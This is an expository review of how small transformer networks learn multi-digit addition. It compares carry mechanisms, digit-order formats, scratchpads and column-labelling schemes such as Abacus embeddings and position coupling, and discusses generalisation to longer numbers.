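A patching experiment could distinguish a decimal place-value sum from a code that keeps only the three-valued carries. In both 2500 + 1500 = 4000 and 2544 + 1544 = 4088, the hundreds certainly carry and the tens and units certainly don't, so the three-valued carries are identical, but the place-value sums are 1.000 and 1.088. In each problem, a researcher would gradually replace the carry signal entering the final MLP layer with the signal from 2111 + 1111 = 3222, where the place-value sum is 0.222, until the thousands digit dropped from 4 to 3.

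If the signal is a decimal place-value sum, almost any replacement should change the digit in the first sum, while the second should need about 10 percent replacement. If the signal depends only on the three-valued carries, both digits should change at the same point. To tell whether such a network uses halving weights or selects the deciding column directly, the researcher could compare 2500 + 1500 with 2555 + 1555 = 4110, where all three lower columns carry. Halving weights give totals of 1/8 and 7/8, so the digit in the first sum should change much sooner, but a network that selects the hundreds column would receive the same signal in both. Comparing 2500 + 1500 with 2555 + 1500 = 4055 would only repeat the previous test, because the tens and units columns each sum to 0 in the first and 5 in the second, which leaves the three-valued carries identical.

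### Digits on a circle

A network can also find the column digit by rotation. The ten digits sit 36 degrees apart around a circle, and the network adds two digits by adding their angles. For 5 + 8, this gives 13 × 36 = 468 degrees, which is one full turn plus 108 degrees, the position of 3. Because a full turn returns to the same position, the network doesn't need to check whether the sum has reached ten.

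This resembles what Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in one-layer networks trained on modular addition. Quirke and colleagues summarise the result as networks using Fourier transforms to turn addition into rotation. But the position on a circle doesn't show whether to carry, because 3 and 13 end up at the same angle. A network doing ordinary addition would have to get the carry from somewhere else, such as the size of the digit sum.

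A network can combine rotation with place values. If it rotates by the column's digit sum plus the place-value sum of the lower columns, the angle already includes the incoming carry. In the hundreds column of 555 + 448, the total is 10.03, which gives 361.08 degrees, just inside the sector for 0. In 555 + 444, the total is 9.99, which gives 359.64 degrees, still in the sector for 9. This method has the same precision problem as before.

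The pentagon in one of Kruthoff's networks is a circular code that repeats every five digits instead of every ten, so a carried one rotates the digit by 72 degrees. Zarechnev's digits also lie on a circle, but all ten fit into an arc of about 69 degrees. Since 0 and 9 are at opposite ends of the arc, the code behaves more like a number line than a cycle.

### Language models trained on text

General language models seem to combine several of these methods. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), cited by Quirke and colleagues, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses lookup tables together with estimates of magnitude. For 36 + 59, a lookup can supply the last digit, 5, and an estimate that the total is in the low nineties then gives 95, so the model doesn't need to represent the carry as a separate value. Nikankin and colleagues likewise found a collection of rules of thumb in other language models. Kruthoff,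 by contrast, found suggestive signs of column steps in three models with 7 billion parameters, but a model could easily use some column steps alongside estimates and lookups. The evidence from language models doesn't determine which method the small specialised networks use.

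## The order of the digits in writing and in learning

A network has to write the digits of its answer in some order, whether it passes carries along, looks ahead or uses a place-value sum. During training, it also gets some digits right before others. In the school method, these two orders are the same. A pupil works out and writes the units digit first, and a beginner who hasn't learned to carry still gets it right.

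A transformer can compute, write and learn the digits of a sum in different orders. The researcher chooses the writing order when formatting the training sums. The computing order depends on which layers and positions compute each digit, and researchers try to reconstruct it by studying the network's circuits. Training curves for the separate digits show the learning order. Gopalani and Hu, for example, trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits and write the units digit first, and it learned the front digit first even though it wrote that digit last.

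### Writing the units first

Reversed order suits carrying because a network like Zarechnev's can recover each carry by comparing the digit it has just written with that column's digit sum. Suppose it has just written s_i, the last digit of a_i + b_i + c_i. If column i didn't carry, s_i is the whole total, so it is at least a_i + b_i. If the column did carry, s_i is the total minus ten, which is at least nine less than a_i + b_i. Therefore:

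c_(i+1) = 1 if s_i is less than a_i + b_i, and 0 otherwise

The written digit matters only when the column's digits sum to 9. It is then 0 if a carry arrived and 9 if none did. For 555 + 448, which the network would write as 3001, the steps are:

| Column | Sum of its digits | Digit written | Carry recovered for the next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 13 | 3 | 1, because the sum is at least 10 |
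| Tens | 9 | 0 | 1, because the sum is 9 and the written digit is 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 0 | 1, for the same reason |
| Thousands | 0 | 1 | none needed |

Each new digit depends on five others: the two in its own column, the two in the column to its right, and the digit just written there. The number stays at five however long the cascade of carries is, because the digit just written already includes any carry from the columns further right.

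Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) use a similar argument in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* to recommend reversed answers. They count three inputs for each answer digit: the column's two digits and the carry from the previous column. But a reversed answer doesn't contain the carries, so the network first has to work out the carry from three other digits.

Trained networks can handle at least short cascades in this order. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues trained a network on reversed sums of two numbers below 1000, then tested it on totals within two of a multiple of 1000, such as 890 + 109 = 999. A network that used only the neighbouring column's own carry would get nearly every total of 1000, 1001 or 1002 wrong. Theirs scored 98.03 percent. The result doesn't show that the network works out carries from the digits it has already written, since it could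 instead use several input columns at once.

Gopalani and Hu found that their reversed-order network attended mostly to the relevant input digits and somewhat less to "the preceding digits". This fits the five-digit rule if the preceding digits belong to the column the network has just finished.

### Writing the highest digit first

In plain order, the network writes s_(i+1) before s_i, and the digits it has written show which columns carried. Since s_(i+1) is the last digit of a_(i+1) + b_(i+1) + c_(i+1), subtraction recovers the carry:

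c_(i+1) = (s_(i+1) − a_(i+1) − b_(i+1)) mod 10

The carry c_(i+1) comes out of column i, but the next digit depends on c_i, the carry into that column. If the digits of column i sum to 9, the two carries are equal, because the column carries only when it receives a carry. The next digit is then 0 if the column carried and 9 if it didn't. If the digits have any other sum, they alone decide whether the column carries, so c_(i+1) gives no information about c_i and the network has to use the digits further right.

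In 2555 + 1448 = 4003, a single step contains all the difficulty:

| Column | Sum of its digits | What the network needs to find the incoming carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 3 | the hundreds, tens and units columns | 4 |
| Hundreds | 9 | the 4 just written, which shows that the hundreds carried | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | the 0 just written, which shows that the tens carried | 0 |
| Units | 13 | nothing, because no carry arrives | 3 |

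The hard step in a cascade is therefore the leftmost digit it reaches, which the network writes before the cascade's other digits. After that, the network needs only five digits to resolve each 9 in the cascade, as it does in reversed order.

Wrong answers could show whether a network uses this shortcut. For 445 + 555, the two-column method that Quirke and Barez describe gives 000000, because it works out every digit from the question alone. A network that made the same mistake at the thousands digit but then relied on its written digits would write 000990, because the 0 in the thousands place would imply that the hundreds hadn't carried.

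Lee and colleagues prove that any algorithm that writes the highest digit first needs access to all the digits of both numbers from the start. They infer that a plain-order network has to learn a more complicated, "global" function. The proof concerns the worst case, such as distinguishing 555 + 445 from 555 + 444. In nine out of ten random sums, the top column alone determines the highest digit, and the network can use the digits it has already written to work out the rest. So plain order is harder than reversed order mainly at the start of a long cascade of carries.

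### Reversed answers and written carries

Lee and colleagues tested four formats on NanoGPT, a small open-source version of the GPT design with six layers, six attention heads per layer and about 10.6 million parameters. They trained the networks from random weights to add two numbers of up to three digits. In a training set of 10,000 sums, 9,000 used three-digit numbers, and the set was split about equally among sums with zero, one, two and three carries.

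Two of the formats add a scratchpad, a record of intermediate steps that the network writes before its answer. The simplified version gives the answer digit and the carry for each column, starting with the units. The detailed version also shows each small addition and the digits still to add.

| Format | What the network writes for 128 + 367 | Training sums needed for perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|
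| Plain | 495 | not reached with 10,000 (slightly over 85 percent) |
| Reversed | 594 | about 2,500 |
| Simplified scratchpad | digit 5, carry 1; digit 9, carry 0; digit 4, carry 0; then 495 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | each column's addition in full, then 495 | 1,000 |

The figure for reversed answers is approximate. Lee and colleagues also write that this format needs more than twice as many sums as the simplified scratchpad, which would put the figure above 4,000.

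A later version of *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller gap between plain and reversed answers. Average accuracy was 92.65 percent for plain order, with a spread of about 2.5 points, and 99.87 percent for reversed order. The advantage of reversed order grew with the length of the numbers. As sums went from five to seven to ten digits, plain order needed more and more training examples, while the other formats needed roughly the same number.

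Lee and colleagues' comparison changes more than the order of the digits, because they put a dollar sign at each end of the reversed sums but not the plain ones. They had found that padding numbers with zeros improved results in both formats, and that a single marker could replace the padding. The networks trained on plain sums had neither the padding nor the marker, so some of their disadvantage may come from the missing marker.

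The scratchpads bring the network closest to the school method because it has to write each carry before using it. With the simplified version, the network can work out the next column from that column's two digits and the written carry, all of which are in the text. This makes column addition easier to learn, but it doesn't show that a network would find the method without being shown the steps.

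A written carry doesn't prove that the network depends on it, either. Lee and colleagues replaced the digits and carries in the simplified scratchpad with random ones but kept the final answers correct. The networks needed more examples but still reached full accuracy. Random carries are useless for working out the answer, so the networks must have found another way. A network trained on correct scratchpads may well use its carries, but good accuracy alone doesn't establish this.

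Scratchpads also make each example longer. When Lee and colleagues counted tokens instead of sums, reversed order was the cheapest way to teach addition. For larger models that had already learned from text, the benefits were uneven. They trained three versions of GPT-3 further on 1,000 sums in each format:

| Model | Plain | Reversed | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
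| Davinci | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Curie | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Ada | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |

Davinci, the largest of the three models, was the only one to gain more from writing the carries in short form than from reversing the answer. The detailed scratchpad worked for all three, perhaps because it leaves the model little to do in each step.

### One rule for every column

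Column addition uses the same rule in every column, so a pupil who can add a 5 in the tens can also add one in the units. Lee and colleagues tested whether their networks transfer what they learn between positions in the same way. They removed every 5 from one position in the training numbers, then measured accuracy on sums with a 5 in that position.

| Position without a 5 in training | Reversed order | Plain order |
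|---|---|---|
| Units | 66% | 76.7% |
| Tens | 94.2% | 78.5% |
| Hundreds | 85.45% | 83.45% |

With all digits present in training, the reversed network had scored at least 99.9 percent on such sums, and the plain network between 87.5 and 91.8 percent. If the networks had learned a separate table for each column, they would have had no entry for a new digit and would usually have been wrong. If they had applied one rule in every column, the missing 5s would have made no difference. The results lie in between, so the networks seem to share part of what they learn across columns.

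The reversed network did worst when the 5 was missing from the units. Lee and colleagues explain that the units column is the only one where the network can learn column sums without interference from carries, so a gap there affects the other columns too. A simpler effect may also contribute, since a wrong first digit in a reversed answer can cause the network to get the next carry wrong.

Another experiment shows that the networks work with digits rather than whole numbers. Lee and colleagues compare learning to add with filling in a large addition table from a few known entries. For two-digit sums, a standard algorithm for filling in the table starts to succeed at about 1,500 entries, close to the point where NanoGPT does, but the algorithm can't fill in a row with no known entries. When Lee and colleagues left 500 of the possible numbers out of training, the reversed network still added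 them without error, because the digits of a missing number appear in many others.

### The highest digit comes first in training

Reversed order lets a network produce the answer from the units digit upwards, but it doesn't make the network learn the digits in that order. Zhao and colleagues trained the same NanoGPT design on a million random examples of adding four numbers below 1000. They recorded the error rate for each answer digit in both the plain and reversed formats. For 349 + 102 + 382 + 907, the plain answer is 1740 and the reversed answer is 0471.

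With both plain and reversed digit order, the network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. It learned faster with plain order, taking about 25,000 training steps to learn the tens and 40,000 to learn the units. In one of the reversed runs, the last of three checkpoints that Zhao and colleagues mark on the learning curves is at 176,000 steps.

The pattern held in most of the variations Zhao and colleagues tried, which included other random starts, two scrambled output orders, reversed input digits, larger networks and a pretrained model with a billion parameters. Networks trained on sums of two numbers also learned the digits in the same order. A variant in which the input positions could attend to each other in both directions was a partial exception, because the units eventually overtook the tens. With two other ways of encoding position,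 the reversed-order network hadn't learned the units digit after more than two million steps.

The answers were already close to the correct total while the lower digits were still wrong. Zhao and colleagues plotted the errors on an axis that reached 800 in the first 2,000 steps, 100 at around 10,000 steps and 20 just after 60,000. A pupil who has half-learned column addition makes a different kind of mistake, such as forgetting a carry into the hundreds, which leaves the last two digits right and the total wrong by 100. The network seems to start with a rough estimate of the total and refine it, which resembles a place-value sum more than column addition.

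Zhao and colleagues also tried scratchpads, but these didn't produce a clean order from units to thousands. This doesn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' results, because Zhao and colleagues' scratchpads begin with the hundreds and don't include carries. Both versions group the digits by place value, and one also adds up each group.

The order in which a network learns the digits is weak evidence about how the finished network adds. A network that learned the thousands digit first might still end up computing column digits and carries. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the network as a black box and don't identify its circuits.

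### What one digit reveals about the answer

Zhao and colleagues explain the order of learning with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They propose that a model first learns the simplest correlations between single input digits and answer digits.

Most answer digits are independent of any single input digit. If one units digit is 7 and the others are random, the last digit of the total is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The same holds in the tens and hundreds. The front digit is the exception, because larger digits in the top column make a larger total more likely. At the start of training, the front digit is therefore the only one that a network can predict better by using a single input digit.

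Zhao and colleagues prove that once the carry out of a column is known, each digit in the column gives some information about the answer digit. For example, if a column doesn't carry and one of its digits is 8, its answer digit must be 8 or 9. They suggest that a network which predicts the thousands digit has begun to represent the carry out of the hundreds, which makes the hundreds digit easier to learn, and that the hundreds digit then helps with the tens, and so on down to the units.

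This could also explain why plain order was faster. In a sum of four three-digit numbers, the thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds. A plain-order network has that carry in its input when it predicts the hundreds digit, while a reversed-order network has to represent it internally before writing it. Zhao and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it follows from their theorem.

An obvious objection is that single digits are the wrong thing to measure. The units digit of the answer depends on nothing except the units digits of the numbers, and together these determine it completely. The size of the difference is easy to calculate for the sum of two long random numbers. Information is measured in bits, with 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 3.32 bits for a random decimal digit:

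| Answer digit | Uncertainty at the start | Information from one digit of the column | Information from both digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front digit (using the top column) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| A middle digit | 3.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Units digit | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |

The front digit of the sum is the only place to start learning if each input digit is considered alone. When the digits in a column are considered together, the units digit is the most predictable, the front digit is nearly as predictable, and the middle digits are the least predictable because of their incoming carry.

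The objection is right about the information available, but training may not be able to use all of it at once. A network improves in small steps, and it gains nothing from combining some of a column's digits if the answer depends on all of them. In a sum of four numbers, even if three of the four units digits are known, the last digit of the total could still be any digit from 0 to 9. In a sum of two numbers, the network has to combine only two digits. On this reasoning, the single-digit measure should be a good guide for sums of four numbers and a poorer one for sums of two.

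Results on multiplication somewhat support the account. When Zhao and colleagues trained a network to multiply a long number by a single digit, it learned the units digit early, alongside the highest digits. In this task, one input digit does give information about the units digit of the answer. For example, an even multiplier always makes the units digit even.

Their main plots are less persuasive than they look. The plots show that the information in the network's predictions rises to the level in the training data just as each digit's error falls. But any network that predicts a digit correctly must reproduce the information in the data, so the match would appear under any explanation of the learning order.

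### Training without the highest digit

A stronger test is to interfere with the first step. In the reversed format, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The units, tens and hundreds digits were still correct, and the network wrote all three before the random one. Yet after hundreds of thousands of training steps, it still got most of those three digits wrong about 90 percent of the time, the error rate expected from guessing.

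Because random answers could have disrupted training in general, Zhao and colleagues ran a control with only correct answers. They stopped counting errors on the thousands digit, so the network was not trained to predict it. Over 800,000 steps, the error on the other three digits again stayed near 90 percent. Learning the thousands digit therefore helps the network learn the lower digits, even though the units digit can be computed without it.

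Randomising the other digits had different effects:

| Digit randomised in reversed answers | Effect on the lower digits |
|---|---|
| Thousands | the network learns none of them |
| Hundreds | error on the tens stays above 20 percent, and the network never learns the units |
| Tens | the network still learns the units |
| Units | there are none, and the network learns all the higher digits |

The third row may fit a chain that passes from each digit to the one below it, although it seems to contradict one. The carry out of the units also affects the hundreds digit whenever it changes the carry out of the tens. With four random numbers this happens in 13.5 percent of sums, so a network can't predict the hundreds digit reliably without taking the units into account. The carry out of the units changes the thousands digit in only about 1.35 percent of sums. That would explain why the network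 could do without the tens but not without the hundreds. These percentages are calculated from the published set-up, and Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In plain order, randomising the thousands digit again stopped the network from learning any other digit. Randomising the hundreds digit only slowed it down. It needed about 125,000 steps to learn the tens digit and 200,000 to learn the units digit, roughly five times as many as usual.

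These experiments support the claim that networks learn the digits of a sum of four numbers from the highest to the lowest, but they don't show that carries are what the digits have in common. A network that learns the thousands digit might also learn useful codes for the size of each digit, or where to direct its attention. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could start training with such codes already in place and leave out the thousands digit.

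### Why the two studies favour different formats

Lee and colleagues found reversed order better and Zhao and colleagues found plain order faster, using almost identical networks, but they measured different things. Lee and colleagues gave the network up to 10,000 sums and measured how many it needed to answer new ones correctly. Zhao and colleagues gave it a million sums and counted training steps. A simple rule that applies to each column should be a great advantage when the network has few examples, but with plenty of them it may matter more that the first digit it writes is also the easiest to start learning.

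The number of addends also matters. With four numbers, a column can pass on a carry of 0, 1, 2 or 3. A network that writes the units first can still recover the carry, but each new digit depends on nine other digits, compared with five when adding two numbers. The data also differ, because Lee and colleagues balanced the number of carries and Zhao and colleagues drew their numbers uniformly. Neither group varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which one reverses the result.

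### Comparing the learning curves

Other researchers have tracked the digits in sums of two numbers. Quirke and Barez found that each answer digit in five-digit addition has its own loss curve in their one-layer network, an observation they credit to Nanda and Lieberum (2022). *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, by Luyu Qiu and colleagues, reports the same for another one-layer network, also on five-digit addition.

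| Study | Numbers added | Order of writing | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and Barez | two, of five digits | plain | front digit first; the units settle quickly once learned |
| Qiu and colleagues | two, of five digits | plain | units much faster than the rest; higher digits more slowly |
| Gopalani and Hu | two, of up to four digits | reversed | front digit first |
| Zhao and colleagues | two or four, of up to three digits | both | from the highest digit to the lowest |

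Some of the differences come from the front digit, which is always 0 or 1 in a sum of two numbers. A network that guesses evenly between two digits has a loss of 0.69, compared with 2.30 for a guess among ten, so the front digit has a lower loss even before the network has learned any addition. Its loss is also easy to reduce, because the top column's own carry gives the right front digit in about 95 percent of random sums.

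This makes Gopalani and Hu's result less surprising. In their network, a digit's simplicity mattered more for learning than its place in the answer. The front digit was the only part of the answer that became accurate while the overall loss was still almost flat, even though it was written last, after several digits that the network couldn't yet get right.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the slower learning of the higher digits to the carries those digits depend on. That explanation fits the middle digits well and is compatible with Quirke and Barez's curves. The two accounts differ over the front digit, which Quirke and Barez's network learned much faster than the others. Their training data contained extra cascades, while Qiu and colleagues used uniformly random digits, but this can't easily explain the faster learning, since cascades should make the front digit harder to predict.

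Quirke and Barez compared sums in which a digit needs a carry with sums in which it doesn't. The loss was equally high for both at first, then fell faster where no carry was needed. Qiu and colleagues found the same lag, and both groups infer that the network must learn column digits before it can use carries, as a pupil does.

The lag could arise without two separate mechanisms, though Quirke and Barez take it as evidence of them. Sums without carries made up 61 percent of their training data and sums with a simple carry 33 percent, so the network had more practice with the first kind. A network that has learned to add the digits in a column but can't yet predict carries will also do better if it leaves the carries out, since more than half of random columns receive none. The lag concerns carries within a column, so it can occur whichever column the network learns first.

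The findings on the units digit are the hardest to reconcile. Both one-layer studies found that the network learned it easily in sums of two numbers, where it depends on only two digits and no carry. Zhao and colleagues found that their network learned it last in sums of four numbers, where it depends on four digits. The number of digits to combine doesn't fully explain this difference, because their network also learned the digits from highest to lowest in sums of two numbers. Their network had six layers instead of one, added shorter numbers and was trained with different settings. Training a one-layer and a six-layer network on the same sums of two numbers would show whether depth makes the difference.

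## Input formats that show which digits share a column

Besides the order of the answer digits, a researcher formatting sums for a network must choose whether to show which digits share a column. A pupil working on paper lines up these digits before adding, but a transformer receives the sum as a single line of tokens and has to find the pairs itself.

### Fixed width

Kruthoff, like Quirke and colleagues, gave every digit its own token and padded shorter numbers with leading zeros so that every number had the same width. This makes it easy to find the digit in the same column of the other number. At a width of three, 45 + 678 becomes the seven tokens 045+678. The 4 is the second token and the 7 in its column is the sixth, four tokens later. At a width of n, the distance in every column is n + 1, because the plus sign adds one token, so a head that learns this one distance can match all the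 columns.

Each answer digit can also be computed at a constant distance from the input digits in its column. If the network writes n + 1 answer digits in plain order, it computes s_i n + 1 tokens after b_i and 2n + 2 tokens after a_i. Reversing only the answer makes the distance vary. The network then computes the units digit one token after b_0, the tens digit three tokens after b_1, and the hundreds digit five tokens after b_2. Reversing the two input numbers as well makes the distance constant again.

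Without padding, the distance depends on the lengths of the numbers:

| Sum as written | Tokens from each digit to its partner |
|---|---|
| 045 + 678 | 4 |
| 678 + 045 | 4 |
| 45 + 678 | 4 |
| 678 + 45 | 3 |
| 45 + 67 | 3 |

In plain order, the distance between two digits in the same column depends only on the length of the second number, so it is 4 in 45 + 678. A head that had learned a distance of 3 from sums like 45 + 67 would match the 5 of 45 with the 7 of 678 and so add units to tens. The network therefore has to determine how long the second number is before it can pair digits correctly. The length of the answer varies too. 45 + 678 is 723 and 45 + 978 is 1023, so the first answer digit is sometimes the hundreds and sometimes the thousands.

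Giving each digit its own token matters as much as the padding. If one token stood for 678, no head could copy the 7 alone, and the network would have to learn which digits each of a thousand tokens contains. Quirke and colleagues cite earlier researchers who attribute the arithmetic ability of LLaMA, a family of language models, mainly to how consistently it splits numbers into tokens.

### What the circuit studies took out of the problem

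With fixed-width numbers, each column occupies the same tokens in every sum, so a network has almost no need to search for the digits that share a column. It can learn the pairs once, as a list of positions or as a single distance. The staircase attention patterns show that the networks did learn the pairs, but the format made this about as easy as possible.

Quirke and colleagues always include an extra leading answer digit, which fixes the length of the answer. The network still has to determine whether that digit is 0 or 1, which is the hard part. Kruthoff avoided the extra digit by using only sums below 1000. His three "=" signs let the network produce all the answer digits at once, so it can't use digits it has already written to work out the others.

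Quirke and colleagues also tried putting a plus sign in front of the answer, which affected neither the accuracy nor the algorithm. Like the longer "equals" that failed to help their one-layer network, the plus sign moves all the answer digits by the same number of tokens, so a single distance still works for every column. Both changes should have little effect on a network that finds its columns by distance or by fixed position.

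### Marking the columns directly

When the numbers vary in length, the input can label the columns instead of keeping digits in the same column a fixed distance apart. One method, index hints, puts a letter in front of each digit to mark its column. In an example from *Position Coupling*, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2. The network can match the 5 with the 4 because both follow a c, however far apart they are.

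Index hints double the length of the text, which can quadruple the training time and memory. The network also has to write the letters of the answer, in addition to the digits. One-layer networks could not learn even the training sums in this format, probably because a letter and its digit are separate tokens, so one layer has to attach each digit to its letter before another can use the letter to find the digit.

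McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, write every number with its units first and add to each digit's vector a learned code for its place in the number. All units digits get one code, all tens digits get the next, and so on. They call these codes Abacus embeddings. The numbers need no padding.

A learned code is useless if it never occurs in training, and short numbers would train only the first few codes if the count always started at 1. McLeish and colleagues therefore start the count at a random number from 1 to 100 during training, using the same start for every number in a batch, so a 20-digit number can train codes up to 119. In testing, the count always starts at 1.

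Position coupling, which another group developed at the same time, also gives the digits of a column the same label, but it keeps the two numbers in their usual order, pads them with zeros and reverses only the answer. If the randomly chosen first label is 6, the hundreds digits of 653 + 049 get label 6, the tens digits 7 and the units digits 8, in both numbers and the answer. Because the digits of a column share a label, it doesn't matter that reversing the answer changes the distances between them.

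### Training lengths and test lengths

The table gives exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right.

| Method | Longest numbers in training | Longer numbers in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints, in the *Position Coupling* replication | 30 digits | 50, then 70 | works up to 50, fails completely from 70 |
| Index hints with a learned distance code | 40 | 100 | 99% at best |
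| Abacus embeddings, standard network | 20 | up to 100 | 92.9% |
| Abacus embeddings, looped network | 20 | up to 100 | 99.1% |
| Abacus embeddings, looped network | 20 | 120 | at least 95% |
| Position coupling | 10 | 70 | over 95% (median) |
| Position coupling | 20 | 135 | over 95% (median) |
| Position coupling | 30 | 200 | over 95% (median) |
| Position coupling | 160 | 500 | over 95% (median) |

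The result in the second row, from a study by Yongchao Zhou and colleagues (2024), is fragile. According to McLeish and colleagues, networks that differed only in their random seeds ranged from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to zero accuracy at 90. A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, and the one in the table also receives the input again at each layer. It made 87 percent fewer errors than a standard network with the same embeddings, so accuracy depended on the architecture as well as the labels.

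Position coupling worked with only one layer of four heads in the networks trained on up to 10, 20 and 30 digits, and the network trained on up to 30 reached the upper limit of the test. Six-layer networks did slightly worse. *Position Coupling* suggests that deeper networks learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths. The one-layer networks also depended on padding and on reversing the answer or all the numbers, whereas the six-layer networks did better without either.

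*Position as Probability* (2025) lists a method that calibrates the attention pattern and scores 100 percent at 50 digits after training on six. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) summarises the field more modestly, describing two- to threefold gains in length with high but imperfect accuracy. That understates the results of the two methods that label columns inside the digit vectors, which reached at least six times the training length.

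The longest sums in recent work come from a different kind of system, small controllers that learn from step-by-step records of an expert doing the addition and so don't have to discover the method. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), several runs added 5,000-digit numbers, the most the test allowed, after training on numbers of at most three digits. Without index hints, ordinary transformers still struggle with binary addition beyond the training length, according to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026).

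All these labels come from a program with the column alignment built in. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) relaxes this requirement with a network that predicts the label of each token it writes, which is closer to how a pupil lines up the numbers without help.

### A one-layer adder for very long numbers

*Position Coupling* also proves, by constructing the network, that a transformer with one layer and two heads can add very long numbers if it has the labels. The network writes the ones digit first, so when it reaches the hundreds digit of 653 + 049, it has already written 2 and 0. One head attends to the digits with the hundreds label, 6 and 0, which add up to 6. The other attends to the digits with the tens label, which are 5, 4 and the 0 just written. Since 5 + 4 is 9 but the written digit is 0, the tens column must have received a carry, which brought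 its total to 10. The network therefore carries 1 into the hundreds column and writes 7.

This is the five-digit rule for reversed answers, so the only thing that has to grow with the length of the numbers is the vector at each position, because it must keep the labels distinct. For a vector of d numbers, with d at least 21, the construction handles lengths up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. At d = 21 this is only two digits, but at d = 37 it is 1,022, and every two further numbers in the vector roughly double it.

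Without any information about position, one layer can't add reliably. The sums 123 + 456 = 579 and 321 + 654 = 975 contain the same tokens, so such a network has to begin both answers with the same digit. By the same study's calculation, it could get at most 6.2 percent of three-digit sums and 0.13 percent of five-digit sums right.

In the trained two-head network described earlier, both heads attended to nearly the same positions as the constructed heads, even on six-digit sums, which were one digit longer than any in training. If the network uses the digits at those positions as the construction does, it follows the pupil's order quite closely, but the only evidence is the attention patterns.

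### Length as a test of the school method

Column addition works at any length. A pupil who can add three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit ones, though perhaps with more mistakes. So if a network fails as soon as the numbers exceed its training lengths, it has learned at most a fixed-width version of the method, even if its circuits closely match the pupil's steps within that width.

Long cascades are rare even in very long sums, so a method can pass the test without handling them. By the same counting as for short sums, a method that consults only three columns to the right of each digit would get about 8.5 percent of random 200-digit sums wrong, while one that consults four would get only 0.9 percent wrong. A score above 95 percent at 200 digits therefore rules out the first method but not the second.

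The Neural GPU, an older network that is not a transformer, learned binary addition from short examples, and a few of its training runs produced models that could add 2,000-digit numbers. But *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* reports that all the trained models failed on certain highly regular sums with only a few digits.

### From three digits to six

Kruthoff tested his original three-digit networks on six-digit sums, and they failed badly. This was inevitable because digits that share a column in a three-digit sum are four tokens apart. In 123456 + 654321, an attention head that had learned this spacing would match the leading 1 with the 5 of the same number.

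He therefore trained new networks on three-digit numbers padded with leading zeros to six digits. Their accuracy on six-digit sums was only 10 to 15 percent. In one run he followed closely, accuracy fell from about 20 percent after 500 passes through the training data to 2 percent after 1,000.

At the earlier point, the staircase already covered all six columns, and one head moved information from each column to the next. But in the three upper columns, the network distinguished less clearly between sums that need a carried 1 and sums that don't. With further training, the attention patterns in those columns decayed. This isn't so surprising, because the upper columns contained only zeros in training, and a network can get those right by always outputting 0.

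Kruthoff repaired the failure with very little extra data. He added 100 six-digit sums to the 150,150 training sums, which is called priming, and accuracy on six digits rose to 93 percent. He also took the unprimed network after 500 passes and trained it briefly on 500 six-digit sums. It then scored 94 percent on six digits and 97 percent on three.

A hundred training sums are too few to teach the network three new columns from scratch. If it had to learn a separate table for each column, and treated 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same entry, those sums would have covered all three upper digit pairs in only about 70 percent of random test sums. The network reached 93 percent, so it must have reused some of what it had learned in the lower columns.

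Kruthoff also notes that the brief extra training changed the overall size of the weights by only 0.2 percent. This is weaker evidence of reuse, because weights can change a lot while their overall size stays the same.

The primed network reused a slightly changed version of the original method. Removing the final MLP layer from the original networks had barely affected sums without carries, but removing it from the primed network damaged nearly everything except the carries in the upper three columns, which depended on a first-layer head. Priming was much less effective in decoders, where priming with 500 six-digit sums raised accuracy only to 59 percent and made three-digit sums worse.

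### Finding columns or carrying

Defenders of the school method can reasonably reply to the length test that a network might have learned to add and carry but be unable to find the right digits in a longer sum. A pupil given 200 digits on one line, without squared paper, might also fail despite knowing how to carry.

McLeish and colleagues argue that finding the columns is harder than carrying. To test this, they used a task with no carrying. The network receives two strings of zeros, one of which contains a single 1, and has to write a string as long as the longer input, with the 1 in the same place. On strings longer than those in training, networks with Abacus embeddings did much better than networks with other position codes. So trouble lining up digits can cause failure even without carries. The test doesn't completely isolate alignment, because most of the errors were answers with one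 zero too many or too few, which suggests that the networks also had trouble counting repeated tokens.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) provides better evidence for the reply. Networks trained only on reversed addition failed on numbers longer than those in their training. When they also trained on a related task with longer numbers, they could add longer numbers too, often up to the length used in that task. One such task was to write each column's digit while ignoring all carries. This task shows a network where the columns are in long numbers but gives no examples of carrying in them. If the network then adds long numbers correctly, it must have learned carrying from the short ones.

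Kruthoff's unprimed network is a counterexample to the general form of the reply, since it attended to the right columns but still got four out of five sums wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) provides another. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, was trained with Abacus-style column labels on sums of up to 20 digits. Its accuracy was 91.8 percent within that range, 72.85 percent at 21 and 22 digits, and 34.2 percent at 23 and 24. The paper stresses that the labels show which digits line up but give no rule for carrying.

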